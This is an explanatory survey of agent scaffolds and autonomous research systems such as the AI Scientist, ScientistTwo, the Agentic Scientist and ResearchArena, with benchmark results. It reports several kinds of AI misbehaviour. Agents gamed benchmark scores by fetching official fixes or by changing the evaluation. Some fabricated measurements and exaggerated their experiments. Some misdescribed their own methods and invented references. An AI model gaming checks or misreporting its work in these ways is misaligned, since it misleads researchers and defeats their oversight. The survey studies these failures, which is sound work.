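# Agent scaffolds around language models and what they would need to do research unsupervised

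## How a scaffold turns a language model into an agent

An agent scaffold is the software around a large language model that lets the model act. It calls the model repeatedly, runs the programs and searches specified in the model's output, and feeds the results back to the model. The model and its scaffold together form an agent, a system that works toward a goal over many steps. Programmers use agents daily through products such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and research groups have built agents that run experiments, analyse data, prove theorems and write papers.

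People still supervise most of this work. Someone picks the problem, writes the program that checks the answers, or reads the results before anybody relies on them. In strictly unsupervised research, a person would set only a broad aim, and people would see nothing more until the agent produced a result that others could rely on. Whether an agent can do this depends on both the model and the scaffold.

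Many engineers call a scaffold a "harness". *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) uses "harness" for everything around the model and notes that some of the literature says "scaffold", while *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) treats the two words as synonyms. Others distinguish them. For example, the glossary in Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) defines scaffolding as what the model works from (its instructions, its tool descriptions and the expected format) and the harness as the code that calls the model, carries out its requests and determines when to stop. The distinction matters mostly to people who train models. For research agents, it is more useful to use "scaffold" in the wide sense that covers both.

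### The loop

A language model on its own is a function from text to text. For an input x it gives a probability to every possible output y, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

The model computes its output using only its fixed weights and the input x. It stops when the output is complete, and nothing carries over to the next call. The model can write a command but cannot run it.

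A scaffold fills these gaps. Lin, Sheng and colleagues (2024), who surveyed the field, describe it as code that manages the order of steps, maintains the state and executes tools. Stripped down, it looks like this:

```
history = [system_prompt, tool_descriptions, task]
for step in 1 .. step_limit:
    if length(history) > context_window:
        history = compact(history)
    output = model(history)
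    append output to history
    if output contains no tool call:
        return output                 # the model has finished
    result = run_tool(output.tool_call)
    append result to history
return "step limit reached"
```

Everything the agent seems to remember is text that the scaffold has put back into the input. The programmer Willison (2025) writes in *I think "agent" may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* that an "LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." The goal implies a stopping rule. According to OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, the model in the Codex scaffold ends its turn by producing an ordinary message to the user, which returns control to the user. When the user replies, the scaffold sends the earlier messages and tool calls again along with the reply.

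Some systems with scaffolds, which Lin and colleagues call workflows, give the model much less freedom to choose what to do. Their example is Agentless, a program that repairs software bugs in a fixed order. It prompts the model to identify suspicious files, then to find the relevant passages in those files, and then to write several candidate patches. The developer has chosen every step. In an agent, the model's output determines the next step, which suits tasks that can't be planned in advance but makes the result harder to predict.

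### A small research task, turn by turn

Suppose a user gives an agent a file of measurements on forty seedlings, twenty of them grown with a fertiliser, and asks whether the fertiliser makes seedlings taller. The agent might answer this in four calls to the model.

| Turn | What the model's input contains | What the model outputs | What the scaffold does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | System prompt, tool descriptions, the user's question | A request to print the first five rows of the file | Prints them and appends them: one column for the group, one for height |
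| 2 | All of that, plus the five rows | A short script that compares the two average heights with a t-test | Runs the script and appends an error message: the word "dead" is not a number |
| 3 | All of that, plus the script and the error | A remark that some plants died, and a new script that drops rows without a number | Runs it and appends the result: 11.9 cm with fertiliser, 10.4 cm without, p = 0.02, 33 plants |
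| 4 | All of that, plus the result | A report that the fertiliser increases height, with no tool call | Ends the loop and hands over the report |

The error at turn 2 added a fact to the input that the model had no way of knowing, and the next call could respond to it. But the repair dropped the rows for the seven plants that had died. If six of those seven had received fertiliser, the fertiliser may have killed almost a third of the plants that received it. The report is misleading even though its arithmetic is right, and this will not trigger an error message. A capable model may well look at the seven rows before it drops them, but nothing in the loop requires it to.

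### What goes into the input

The system prompt is the standing instructions at the top of every input. It gives the agent's role and rules, and often advice on how to work. Developers used to write long system prompts, but Anthropic has removed more than 80 percent of Claude Code's for its more advanced models, according to its *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026).

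A tool call is model output in a format the scaffold can parse, typically a tool's name and a list of arguments. A tool can be almost anything. Lin and colleagues list web search, a database, a scratch pad, a question to the user and another language model. Some scaffolds have the model write Python instead of using a fixed format, so a single call can contain loops and store intermediate results. The smallest scaffold in wide use, mini-SWE-agent, offers one tool, the command line.

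Between reading and acting, most agents also produce internal reasoning, which is text that works through the problem without triggering a tool. The remark at turn 3 above that some plants had died was an example. It used a few tokens and influenced what came after it.

All of this has to fit into the context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in per call. Each call sends the history again, so the amount of text the model reads grows quickly. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on ProgramBench, a benchmark that has them rebuild whole programs from scratch. With the model Qwen3.7-Max in mini-SWE-agent, an average run took 104 steps, during which the model read about 4 million tokens and wrote about 47,000. Mini-SWE-agent does nothing to limit this growth, and a run ends when its history no longer fits in the context window.

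Claude Code and the open-source scaffold OpenCode instead use compaction, which replaces the older part of the history with a summary. Anthropic also offers a milder measure, which deletes old tool results that the agent could fetch again but keeps a record of the call. A summary always loses some information, which can hurt performance. When Hu and colleagues added a compression module to mini-SWE-agent, the two models they tested read 54 and 77 percent fewer tokens but scored 4.9 and 3.9 points lower. They attribute the drop to summaries leaving out detailed requirements that ProgramBench requires an agent to keep track of over a long run.

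One remedy is for the agent to keep notes in a file outside the context window, where they survive compaction and even a complete restart. In *Agentic-imodels* (2026), an agent searches for statistical models that other language models can interpret, and it logs the name, basic idea and scores of each attempt in a spreadsheet file.

Subagents also save room. A subagent is a separate model loop that an agent starts for part of the job, with its own fresh history. It may read fifty files, but the parent agent receives only its report. The gain depends on what the subagent is for. Hu and colleagues tried subagents with a purpose specific to ProgramBench, such as studying how the original program behaves or comparing its output with the copy's. These raised the two models' scores by 5.9 and 4.5 points, more than any other single component. Subagents with generic roles, such as "architecture design"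 and "code generation", lowered the scores, probably because they produced documents the parent had to read but could not use.

The verifier is a program, proof checker or model that judges whether a result is right, or better than the last one. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) sums up earlier experiments and notes that self-correction without external feedback is unreliable and that models often fail to verify their own outputs. A good verifier is valuable because, like the error message at turn 2, it adds information that the model did not generate itself.

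### From ReAct to the scaffolds of 2026

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) introduced the pattern of alternating reasoning with action. An agent normally picks its next action from a set A, such as "open the drawer" or "search for this name". ReAct enlarges the set to A ∪ L, where L is all of language. An element of L is a thought, which only adds text to the context that the next call reads. It doesn't change the outside world or produce an observation.

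Their main comparison used ALFWorld, a text game in which the player has to find and use objects around a simulated house. The model, Google's PaLM-540B, received a few worked examples and then played 134 unfamiliar games. Yao and colleagues included thoughts in the examples for one condition and removed them for the other, leaving the actions. The best of six trials with thoughts succeeded in 71 percent of games and the worst in 48 percent, while the best trial without thoughts succeeded in 45 percent.

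Why ReAct worked is less certain. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) re-examined its performance on ALFWorld and attributed it to the close similarity between the worked examples and the test problems. Even replacing a word in the examples with a synonym could reduce performance. This is a serious objection to ReAct as an account of how models plan, but not to the loop itself, which nearly every later agent has kept. Yao and colleagues also reported a fault that later became notorious: on questions that required looking things up in Wikipedia, the model often repeated its previous thoughts and actions and failed to stop repeating them.

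AutoGPT made that fault famous. Toran Bruce Richards, the founder of a video game company, released it on March 30, 2023, a few weeks after GPT-4 came out. The user typed in a goal, and the program had GPT-4 split it into subtasks and work through them with a web browser and a file system, with no further instruction and no check on its progress except the model's own judgement. It became the top trending project on the code-sharing site GitHub, but it mostly did not work. The context window was small, so the agent lost track of what it had already done and attempted the same subtask again. *Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2023) attributes this looping to the chaining of thoughts, in which each step started from the previous one and the agent did not recognise that it was stuck or had drifted off the task.

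AutoGPT did poorly on the benchmark *GAIA* (2023), which has 466 questions that people find easy but that take several steps to answer, each with a single correct answer. On the easiest level, it did worse than GPT-4 without any tools, though according to the paper, the way AutoGPT called GPT-4 may have been at fault. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Claude Opus 4 in a general-purpose scaffold scored 64.8 percent on GAIA's public questions. But some newer agents still got stuck in loops, as AutoGPT had. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) found that agents running on smaller models, including GPT-4o-mini, frequently repeated the same failed click on a web page.

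Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) shifted attention to the model's tools in *SWE-agent*. They reasoned that the command line suits people and that a model might do better with an interface of its own. They gave GPT-4 Turbo a file viewer that shows 100 lines at a time, a search command that returns a short summary, and an edit command that immediately shows the changed lines and rejects any edit that breaks the syntax. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real bug reports from Python projects, the agent fixed 18.0 percent of the bugs, compared with 11.0 percent for the same model with an ordinary command line.

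Removing the parts one by one showed how sensitive the model was to small design choices. Without the syntax check, the score fell to 15.0 percent. A search tool that imitated a human editor, with a button for the next result, did worse (12.0 percent) than no search tool at all (15.7), because the agent clicked through every hit until its budget or its context window ran out. Keeping only the last five tool results in full gave 18.0 percent, compared with 15.0 for keeping the whole history. Hu and colleagues' finding on compression seems to point the other way, but their task was different. In bug repair, an old view of a file is out of date as soon as the agent edits it, while a program's specification stays valid to the end of the run.

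Since then, models have improved so much that the scaffold matters much less on this kind of work. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collects results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 such bug reports. In the same scaffold, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 49.0 percent and Claude Opus 4 scored 73.2 percent. Liu and Han ran the cleanest comparison, testing seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent. Unlike earlier studies, they also repeated runs with nothing changed to measure how much scores vary by chance. No scaffold led consistently. On the hardest 45 tasks, switching scaffolds changed the outcome of a median of 13 percent of tasks, and so did rerunning the same scaffold. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 93 to 95 percent of the other tasks in all three scaffolds, including the one that provides only a command line.

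On the other side, *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites gaps of 34 points between two scaffolds around the same model, for both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. One scaffold was SWE-agent and the other a generalist, so part of the gap probably comes from how well each fitted the benchmark. Liu and Han mention a scaffold that scored 19.1 percent with a minimal connection to the test and 73.4 percent with a full one. They also found real effects in particular pairings. OpenCode lowered one Qwen model's score by 8 to 9 points, apparently because it did not let the model continue answers that had hit the length limit.

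A richer scaffold may matter more on longer tasks. Hu and colleagues found that OpenCode's lead over mini-SWE-agent in bug repair shrank from about 6 points to 2.7 as the Qwen models got better. On ProgramBench, which tests building programs, only the strongest models used the richer scaffold consistently, and it raised their scores by 7 to 9 points. They tested open-weight models with extended reasoning switched off, so the figures may not apply to the best models of late 2026. Still, research is more like building a program than fixing a known bug, so the ProgramBench result may be the more relevant one.

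### Scored tasks, open-ended tasks and four decisions

SWE-bench, GAIA and ProgramBench consist of scored tasks, meaning that a verifier can measure success automatically by a rule fixed in advance. Most research lacks such a verifier. Hu and colleagues call ProgramBench "open-ended" because the agent has to plan a whole program, but a set of tests still measures how well it did. In a truly open-ended task, deciding what would count as a good answer is part of the work. For example, asking whether a fertiliser is any good is open-ended, while predicting the heights of a thousand more seedlings with the smallest error is a scored task.

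Scores make long unattended runs practical. In *Agentic-imodels*, the agent edits one file, runs two evaluations that people wrote, checks whether the scores have improved, saves them and begins again. If the agent stops, the scaffold automatically sends it the word "Continue". This goes on until the user decides to end the run, typically after 50 to 200 rounds.

They also had to instruct the agent not to memorise the answers to the test. Gaming the score in this way, also called reward hacking, is a constant danger with scored tasks. It means raising the measured result without achieving what the measure was meant to capture. Liu and Han ran into it by accident in their early runs, when the agents had web access. In 71 percent of the trials with DeepSeek and Qwen models, the agent fetched the official fix from GitHub, which the tests alone could not have distinguished from one the agent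 had worked out itself. Liu and Han discarded those runs and removed web access.

So a supervisor does more than check answers. In research, the supervisor makes four decisions that an agent working alone would have to make itself.

Somebody has to choose the research question, and in the seedling example the user chose a narrow one. If the user had asked whether the fertiliser helps, the dead plants would have been the main finding. Choosing well means guessing which questions will be worth the effort, and there is no score to check that guess against when it is made.

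The next step is to choose a method, which includes deciding what data to collect, what to compare, and how to handle seven rows that read "dead". In a workflow, these choices are fixed before the run starts, but an agent makes them during the run, often in a line of code that nobody reads. A poor choice seldom produces an error message.

Deciding whether the result holds is the step that a verifier can take over, where one exists. A proof checker can establish that a proof is valid, and a set of tests establishes that a program passes those tests. The p-value of 0.02 in the example means only that a height difference this large would be unusual if fertiliser made no difference to the surviving plants. A person would then ask what else could explain the result and run another check. An agent can do the same, but if the second check relies on the assumption that spoiled the first, the two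 checks will agree.

Finally, scaffolds use crude limits on steps or money to determine when an agent should stop or start over. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023) added a rule to end any run in which the agent kept issuing near-identical commands. Yang and colleagues set a limit of 4 dollars per bug, and the agent submitted 93 percent of its correct fixes before reaching it, which suggests that a run that goes on for long has usually gone wrong already. An agent can also stop gathering information too late or too early. When rebuilding the data-processing tool jq on ProgramBench, an agent queried the original program 133 times, ran short of budget and passed 25 percent of the tests. In a better scaffold, it made 43 queries and passed 68 percent. With the calendar program calcurse, the agent made only 3 queries before it started writing and passed 62 percent,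 but with 45 queries it passed 75 percent.

Researchers use "research judgment" or "taste" to mean skill at picking worthwhile questions and adequate tests, and at knowing when to abandon an approach. A scaffold can give a model more steps in which to use this judgment, and a verifier can partly compensate if the model lacks it.

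## The AI Scientist and its successors: research as a fixed pipeline

In the AI Scientist, a system from the Tokyo company Sakana AI and several universities, language models make all four of these decisions, each at a set point in a fixed order of stages. The models propose a question, check that it is new, write code, run experiments, plot the results, write a paper and review it. *The AI Scientist* (2024) introduced the system. *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) removed the need for starting code written by people, and *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) described both versions in the journal *Nature*. The system works only on machine learning, where the experiments are programs.

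### From idea to manuscript

The user names a subfield, and a model proposes batches of ideas, many of them variations on ideas in a growing archive. The model gives each idea a hypothesis, an experimental plan and scores from 1 to 10 for how interesting, novel and feasible it is. To check novelty, the model searches Semantic Scholar, a database of scientific papers, for up to ten rounds, and the system discards any idea that is too close to published work. This check can catch duplicates, but the system's only measure of whether a question is worth answering is the interest score the model gave its own idea.

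The first version then needs a template, which is human-written code that reproduces a standard training run, such as training a small language model on Shakespeare. The model plans up to five experiments and carries them out in order by editing the template through Aider, an open-source coding assistant. When a run crashes, Aider receives the code and the error message and gets up to four attempts to fix the code. Each experiment can run for up to two hours. Afterwards, the model writes notes in a journal for use in later stages.

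The template fixes much of the method in advance, including the data, the measure of success and the baseline (the existing method to beat). Each new topic needs another template. The experiments also run in sequence, each edit building on the last, and Yamada and colleagues found that this often made the research short-sighted.

The model writes the paper by filling in a blank conference template section by section from its journal and plots, and it searches for related work in up to 20 rounds. A separate component, the Automated Reviewer, then has OpenAI's o4-mini write five reviews under the guidelines of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. A sixth call merges the reviews into a decision.

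Lu and colleagues tested this reviewer on 2025 submissions to ICLR, another leading conference, which were too recent to be in the model's training data. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its hit rates on accepted and rejected papers, was 66 percent, which matches how well one human committee at NeurIPS predicted another's decisions. But the Automated Reviewer was far more lenient. It accepted 52 percent of the papers that ICLR had rejected, while the human figure was 17 percent. It is a weak final check on whether a result holds, but it is still useful for comparing versions of the system, and it gave higher scores to papers from newer models and longer searches.

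### Tree search over experiments

The template-free version starts from something like the abstract of a grant proposal, and a model writes all the code. An experiment manager splits the work into four stages: building a working prototype, tuning settings such as the learning rate, running the main experiments, and running ablations, which remove or change one component at a time to find out what it contributes.

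Each stage runs its own search over a tree. A node in the tree is one complete attempt, with its plan, script, results, plots, any error message, and a model's comments on the code and the plots. The search works roughly like this:

```
tree = [best node of the previous stage]
while the stage is not finished:
    parents = []
    repeat for several slots:
        with probability p:  add a buggy node to parents
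        otherwise:           add the most promising working node
    for each parent, in parallel:
        child = new plan and code        # a repair or a refinement
        run child for at most one hour, then plot the results
        mark child as buggy or working
        add child to tree
pass the best leaf on to the next stage
```

A child of a buggy node is an attempt to fix it using the stored error message, while a child of a working node is an attempt to improve it. A node also counts as buggy if a model that can read images finds a fault in its plots, such as a missing legend. In one run, which studied image classifiers that rely on shortcuts such as colour, the first node built a dataset of handwritten digits with biased colours. Later nodes fixed a crash, added photographs of faces and then of birds, and replaced a skewed split of the data. At the end of each stage, the manager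 repeats the best experiments with different random seeds to calculate the average and spread of the results.

The system stops expanding weak branches rather than rejecting them outright, and at the end of the stage it carries only the best leaf forward. GPT-4o picks the promising nodes based on measured performance, training progress and plot quality. The tree search comes from AIDE, a program for machine learning engineering that scores each node with a single number, such as validation accuracy. An open-ended question has no such number, so the search favours whatever the model rates as convincing, and a mistake that makes the results look better can help a branch survive.

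The rules for ending each stage are cruder. The first stage ends when a prototype runs, the second when training is stable on at least two datasets, and the last two when the computing budget runs out. No stage sends the system back to choose a different question. A full run takes from several hours to more than 15 hours.

### Three papers in blind review

The team submitted three manuscripts from the template-free version to an ICLR 2025 workshop on negative results, with the consent of the organisers and the conference leadership. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions might come from an AI system, but not which ones. One manuscript received scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, above the average acceptance threshold and in roughly the top 45 percent. The team then withdrew it, as agreed beforehand. The other two did not reach the threshold. The workshop accepted about 70 percent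 of submissions, compared with 32 percent at the main conference. The team judged that none of the three manuscripts was good enough for the main conference.

People chose what to submit. The system produced about twenty ideas from the workshop's theme, and about twenty more after the team changed the prompt to ask for applied topics. The team picked three of these roughly forty ideas, ran the whole pipeline several times on each with different random seeds, and selected the best manuscript for each idea. The team also checked that the code ran and did what the idea required, but nobody edited the text, code or results.

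Yamada and colleagues compare their role to that of a professor who decides which students' work is ready for review. Lu and colleagues add that the same papers would have existed without any filtering, but among others and at a higher total cost. Both points are fair, but deciding which work is ready is part of the research, and here humans did it. *XScientist* (2026), which presents a later system built partly on the same code, warns against treating the outcome as an unbiased success rate of one in three.

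Even without the selection, one acceptance would be weak evidence. If three papers each had an independent 70 percent chance of acceptance, the workshop's average, at least one would get in 97 percent of the time. If each had a 20 percent chance, at least one would get in about half the time.

The successful paper tested whether penalizing large changes between successive internal representations helps a neural network handle new combinations of familiar parts, and reported that it did not. The reviewers liked the clear account of a failure and asked for a better motivation, more types of network and more tasks. When Yamada and colleagues read the code, they found an overlap of about 57 percent between the training data and the test data, which could significantly affect the results. They also found that one of the paper's figures contradicted its text. Their summary of the reviewers' criticisms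 includes neither problem.

This is less surprising given how conference review works. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, note that NeurIPS asks reviewers to examine a paper's core arguments but not to verify every line. They also describe experiments in 2014 and 2021 in which NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review had been repeated. The figures will differ for a workshop with a lower bar, but a single decision near the threshold is weak evidence of a paper's quality there too.

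Another problem is that papers are now cheap to generate, so a developer can submit many and report only the acceptances. Lu and colleagues reported all three outcomes and stated that they had tried no other venue, so this problem does not apply to their test. Other developers may not disclose their rejections, and readers usually have no way of finding out.

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tested two open-source AI scientist systems for faults that may not be visible in a finished paper: poorly chosen benchmarks, leaks of test data, misuse of metrics, and selection of favourable results after the fact. It found several of them, and recommends that journals and conferences require the code and logs along with the paper.

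*ScientistOne* (2026) audited 15 papers from AI Scientist-v2. All 159 references were genuine, but checking the code revealed problems. Rerunning it reproduced only 5 of 12 reported scores, the described method matched the code in 5 of 15 papers, and the code broke the rules of the task in 10 of 15. For such reasons, the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) argues that a system that writes manuscripts automates the production of research artifacts but does not yet provide the independent verification needed to trust its findings.

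### ScientistTwo and 107 published results

*ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), from Google Cloud AI Research and the University of Waterloo, set the more concrete goal of outperforming a published method. It used Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8 in a loop. In most stages, one agent produces a candidate, and a critic agent accepts it, rejects it or returns it with comments for another agent to revise, up to a fixed number of rounds.

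| Stage | What the agents produce | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Limitations | A list of weaknesses in the published method | The list can guide a new improvement |
| Seed ideas | Ideas ranked by novelty | Enough distinct ideas |
| Small trial | Code and results on part of the benchmark | Better than the reproduced baseline |
| Full trial | Code and results on the whole benchmark | Better than the published result |
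| Ablations | Results with components changed or removed | A clear account of where the gain comes from |
| Draft and rebuttal | A manuscript, plus new experiments that answer a simulated review | A score of at least 8 out of 10, or no rounds left |
| Meta-review | A verdict on the manuscript and its review | Good enough for a leading conference |

Unlike the AI Scientist, this system can return to earlier steps. It uses the logs of both successful and failed ideas to propose the next round. Each round also includes some untried seed ideas, so that the search does not stay close to its first success. After a poor meta-review, the system can go back to the method itself. The research problem, however, stays fixed throughout. The survey *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that people supplied the problems, along with their datasets and metrics.

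The problems came from 107 papers accepted at three leading conferences, NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML. ScientistTwo beat the published result on 86 of them, or 80 percent. The average relative improvement on those 86 was 25.2 percent, but the median was 7.7 percent, because a minority of very large gains raised the average. In one case, ScientistTwo improved a forecasting method that looks up similar curves from the past and uses them to correct its prediction. It split these curves into slow trends and short ripples, and added a component that determines how much to trust each and a switch that turns the correction off when it does not help on validation data. The average squared error over seven datasets fell from 0.1940 to 0.1892, or about 2.5 percent.

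Gains this small call for some caution. The system keeps ideas that beat the published number on the full benchmark, then uses the same benchmark to pick the best of them. Some may have come out ahead partly by luck, and Luo and colleagues warn about this kind of selection after the fact. Luck is a less plausible explanation for the large gains. In another test, the system improved on its own results. Starting from a published method for splitting text into tokens, it achieved successive gains of 10.9, 9.6 and 8.2 percent.

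Nam and colleagues took their integrity audit from *ScientistOne* and applied it to the 49 successful papers based on ICML problems. All the reported scores were reproducible, no code broke the task's rules, none of the 1,814 references was invented, and every paper described its code correctly. Without the system's dedicated correction agents, one of 50 papers rested on gaming the score, 19 of 1,840 references were invented, and 11 of 50 papers misdescribed their own method. The system discarded the paper that gamed the score and corrected the errors in the others. The audit is good evidence that the papers match their code, but it does not test whether the gains would hold on new data.

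The papers' ratings come from AI reviewers, whose reliability is in doubt. One of them, ScholarPeer, also supplies the reviews inside the loop. It gave the 86 papers an average of 7.5 out of 10 and accepted 92 percent. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which was not part of the loop, gave them an average of 5.7 and accepted 72 percent. It gave the human-written NeurIPS papers an average of 5.5 and accepted 76 percent, and it gave the ICML papers, which the conference had selected as spotlights, an average of 6.1 and accepted 97 percent. On the ICML problems, a second round of review and revision raised ScholarPeer's average from 6.9 to 7.6, while the Stanford reviewer's fell from 5.8 to 5.7. That round seems to have tailored the papers to ScholarPeer without otherwise improving them.

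Nine experienced reviewers compared a smaller sample of 33 papers with human-written ones. They rated the system's papers about equal overall, with slightly less sound methods and a better breadth of experiments. A run took 2.5 days and cost $3,765 on average. Nam and colleagues acknowledge that the system does not consistently match spotlight papers, and they leave moving beyond local refinements to future work.

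### The Agentic Scientist and the narrow search

Sakana AI's own successor starts from a similar complaint. Lange, Grillotti and colleagues (2026) write in *The Agentic Scientist* that fully autonomous research agents have a limited "ideation radius". These agents take small steps toward a higher score and can end up just tuning settings. The new system can run alone, but a researcher can also steer it.

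A program called the meta-controller runs several coding agents in parallel and checks their work at each stage against a rubric, a written list of requirements. A run begins with a task specification, which contains a starting program and a program that scores candidates. In each research cycle, an ideation agent reads the earlier results but is not allowed to run anything. It writes down a falsifiable hypothesis, a plan and the rubric items that apply. An execution agent then implements the plan and tests it.

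The system considers an idea fully tested once every rubric item is met, but it replaces a worker's best program only with a correct one that scores higher. The workers exchange conclusions between cycles. After the search, other agents run baselines and ablations on the winning program and write a paper in which each claim links to its data. An audit agent then looks for claims that go beyond the evidence.

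Lange and colleagues ran 70 such projects on five tasks, with various models in four coding scaffolds (Codex, Claude Code, OpenCode and Pi). The choice of model mattered more than the scaffold, as Liu and Han had found for bug repair. In a separate task, the system had to improve the training of a small language model on mathematics problems. Two parallel workers reached about the same score as one in less than half the time, and four did no better than two. Shared memory also sped up the search, but the difference in final scores was not statistically significant. Lange and colleagues conclude that reliable autonomy depends on the orchestration as well as the model, but their ablations, with three runs per setting, support this mainly for speed.

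On the same task, in two of three runs with the Kimi K3 model, the agent changed how the system tested the trained model, for instance by taking a majority vote over several answers instead of using a single answer. That raised the score without improving the training. The instructions had asked for a better training algorithm but had not explicitly ruled out changes to the test, and no rubric item covered them. Neither the scoring program nor the rubric checks caught the change, and the team discovered it only when going through the programs by hand. GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, by contrast, followed the instructions so literally that it never adjusted the settings after changing the algorithm, which held back its results.

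The system produced its only externally reviewed paper jointly with human researchers. The paper was about a way of training neural networks without backpropagation, the standard method, and the 2026 artificial life conference (ALIFE) accepted it as a talk. The researchers chose the direction, the benchmarks and the initial rubrics. Before submission, they checked every result and reference, inserted text equal to 17.5 percent of the manuscript's length and deleted 10.7 percent. They changed a claim that the new method "significantly exceeds" a standard one to say that the two were on a par. They also removed citations that did not support the text and added a citation to the original work on the method, which the system had left out.

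The autonomous search seems to be narrower on some tasks than on others. In the mathematics task, the best program raised test accuracy from 47.8 to 68.0 percent, but only by combining techniques from recent papers.

A run with Claude Opus 5 went further. It started from a published method that turns a document into extra weights for a language model, so the model can answer questions without the document in its context window. The method processes a long document in chunks and merges the resulting weights, which mixes up facts from different chunks. Redesigning the network and changing the training objective left accuracy at or below 51.7 percent. The system then used the question to choose which chunk's weights to apply, and accuracy rose to 90.8 percent, then to 98.0 percent with two smaller changes. The generated paper concluded that the problem had been routing, or finding the right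 chunk for the question. That is a real diagnosis, but so far only for an artificial test with numbers hidden in long texts. People had chosen the test and supplied the original paper and its code.

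## Agents reviewing agents: ResearchArena and the society of 936

Critic agents removed most of the invented references and misdescribed methods from ScientistTwo's papers. But it was people who found, by going through the code, that the Agentic Scientist had changed its own test and that the AI Scientist's workshop paper had mixed training data with test data. Whether agents can take over this kind of checking depends heavily on what they can inspect.

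In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three ordinary coding agents write 117 computer science papers, then compared the verdicts of reviewers who saw only the paper with those of reviewers who could also open the code and results.

The ResearchArena scaffold gives an agent a topic, such as compiler optimization or computer vision, and takes it through four stages: finding an idea, running experiments, writing the paper and review. Short guidelines describe what the agent must deliver at each stage, such as a testable hypothesis, but don't prescribe the research itself. In the first three stages, the agent scores its own work and revises it for up to three rounds if the score is too low. The three agents were Claude Code running the model Opus 4.6, Codex running GPT-5.4, and Kimi Code, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, running K2.5. Each wrote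 three papers on each of 13 topics, at about $9 per paper.

### With and without the code

The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which also rated ScientistTwo's papers, reads only the manuscript. It gave Claude Code's papers an average of 5.45 out of 10, about the same as the 5.42 average for human submissions to ICLR 2025.

The Stanford reviewer barely separates good papers from bad ones. Zhang and colleagues had it score 100 papers accepted by ICLR and 100 rejected ones. Human reviewers had scored the accepted papers 1.52 points higher on average, but the Stanford reviewer scored them only 0.25 points higher. Going by its written recommendations, it would have accepted 52 percent of the rejected human papers and 41 percent of Claude Code's.

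In the second review, each of the three agents reviewed all 117 papers with read-only access to the author's files. They compared each paper's numbers with the results files, checked whether the code did what the paper described, and looked up the references. Average scores fell for all three authors. The best paper averaged 6.0, while acceptance required an 8. Stricter instructions may explain some of the drop, but Zhang and colleagues did not put any human papers through this review to check.

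The reviewers also disagreed widely about the same papers. Codex gave an average of 2.9, Claude Code 4.0 and Kimi Code 5.7, a wider spread than the one between the best and worst author. Zhang and colleagues attribute this mostly to some reviewers being harsher overall, not to favouritism, and Kimi Code rated the other two agents' papers above its own. But only Codex ranked Codex's papers first. It may have favoured its own style or given more weight to honest reporting, where Codex's papers were strongest.

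Finally, two of the human researchers went through every paper, its files and both sets of reviews. They judged integrity and left novelty to the automatic reviewers, because anyone can check a number against the results file, while novelty is a matter of opinion.

| | Claude Code | Codex | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, paper only | 5.45 | 4.93 | 4.24 |
| Average score, with code and results | 4.60 | 4.51 | 3.38 |
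| Papers that do not match their own files | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| Papers with invented or incorrect references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
| Papers with underpowered experiments | 26% | 41% | 82% |
| Papers that depart from the experimental plan | 18% | 21% | 33% |
| Average hours per paper | 13.0 | 6.8 | 4.1 |

### Fabricated, underpowered and missing experiments

The inspection found that the experiments failed in three ways, the worst of which was fabrication. In a Kimi Code paper on adapting image models to new conditions, the "measurements" were produced by sampling around benchmark results written into the program in advance. Claude Code was more likely to exaggerate when its experiments came out weak. In one paper, it claimed to test compiler behaviour on 87 benchmark programs, but the files supported only 20.

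An underpowered experiment offers too little evidence for its conclusion, for instance because it uses one small dataset or a single random seed. Codex tested one version of one model on one small set of pictures to find out whether text descriptions of image damage help an image recognition model. It often called such papers pilot studies, which is honest and partly explains why it fabricated so little, but a reader learns little from the result.

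In the third kind of failure, a mismatch between plan and execution, the agent leaves out something it had planned, such as a comparison with an existing method. Kimi Code planned 13.2 experiments per paper, which seems to have been more than it could carry out, and it filled some of the gaps with made-up numbers. Codex planned only 5.7 and mostly carried them out, so its failing seems to have been planning too little. Claude Code planned 10.6, spent the most time on them, and had the lowest rates of both underpowered experiments and departures from the plan.

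The agents' reviews of their own work did not prevent any of this. Kimi Code's score for its own idea rose in every round of revision, by 3.0 points on average, yet its papers came out worst.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether more computing power would help by having Codex repeat the eight topics that need graphics processors on much faster chips. Its average score with code access fell slightly, from 4.50 to 4.26, with gains on three topics, losses on four and no change on one. They conclude that the bottleneck was the design of the experiments. A faster chip finishes a study of one small dataset sooner, but the agent still has to decide that it needs a second. They did not repeat the test with the other two agents. Kimi Code was more ambitious than Codex, but it did not use all the computing time it had.

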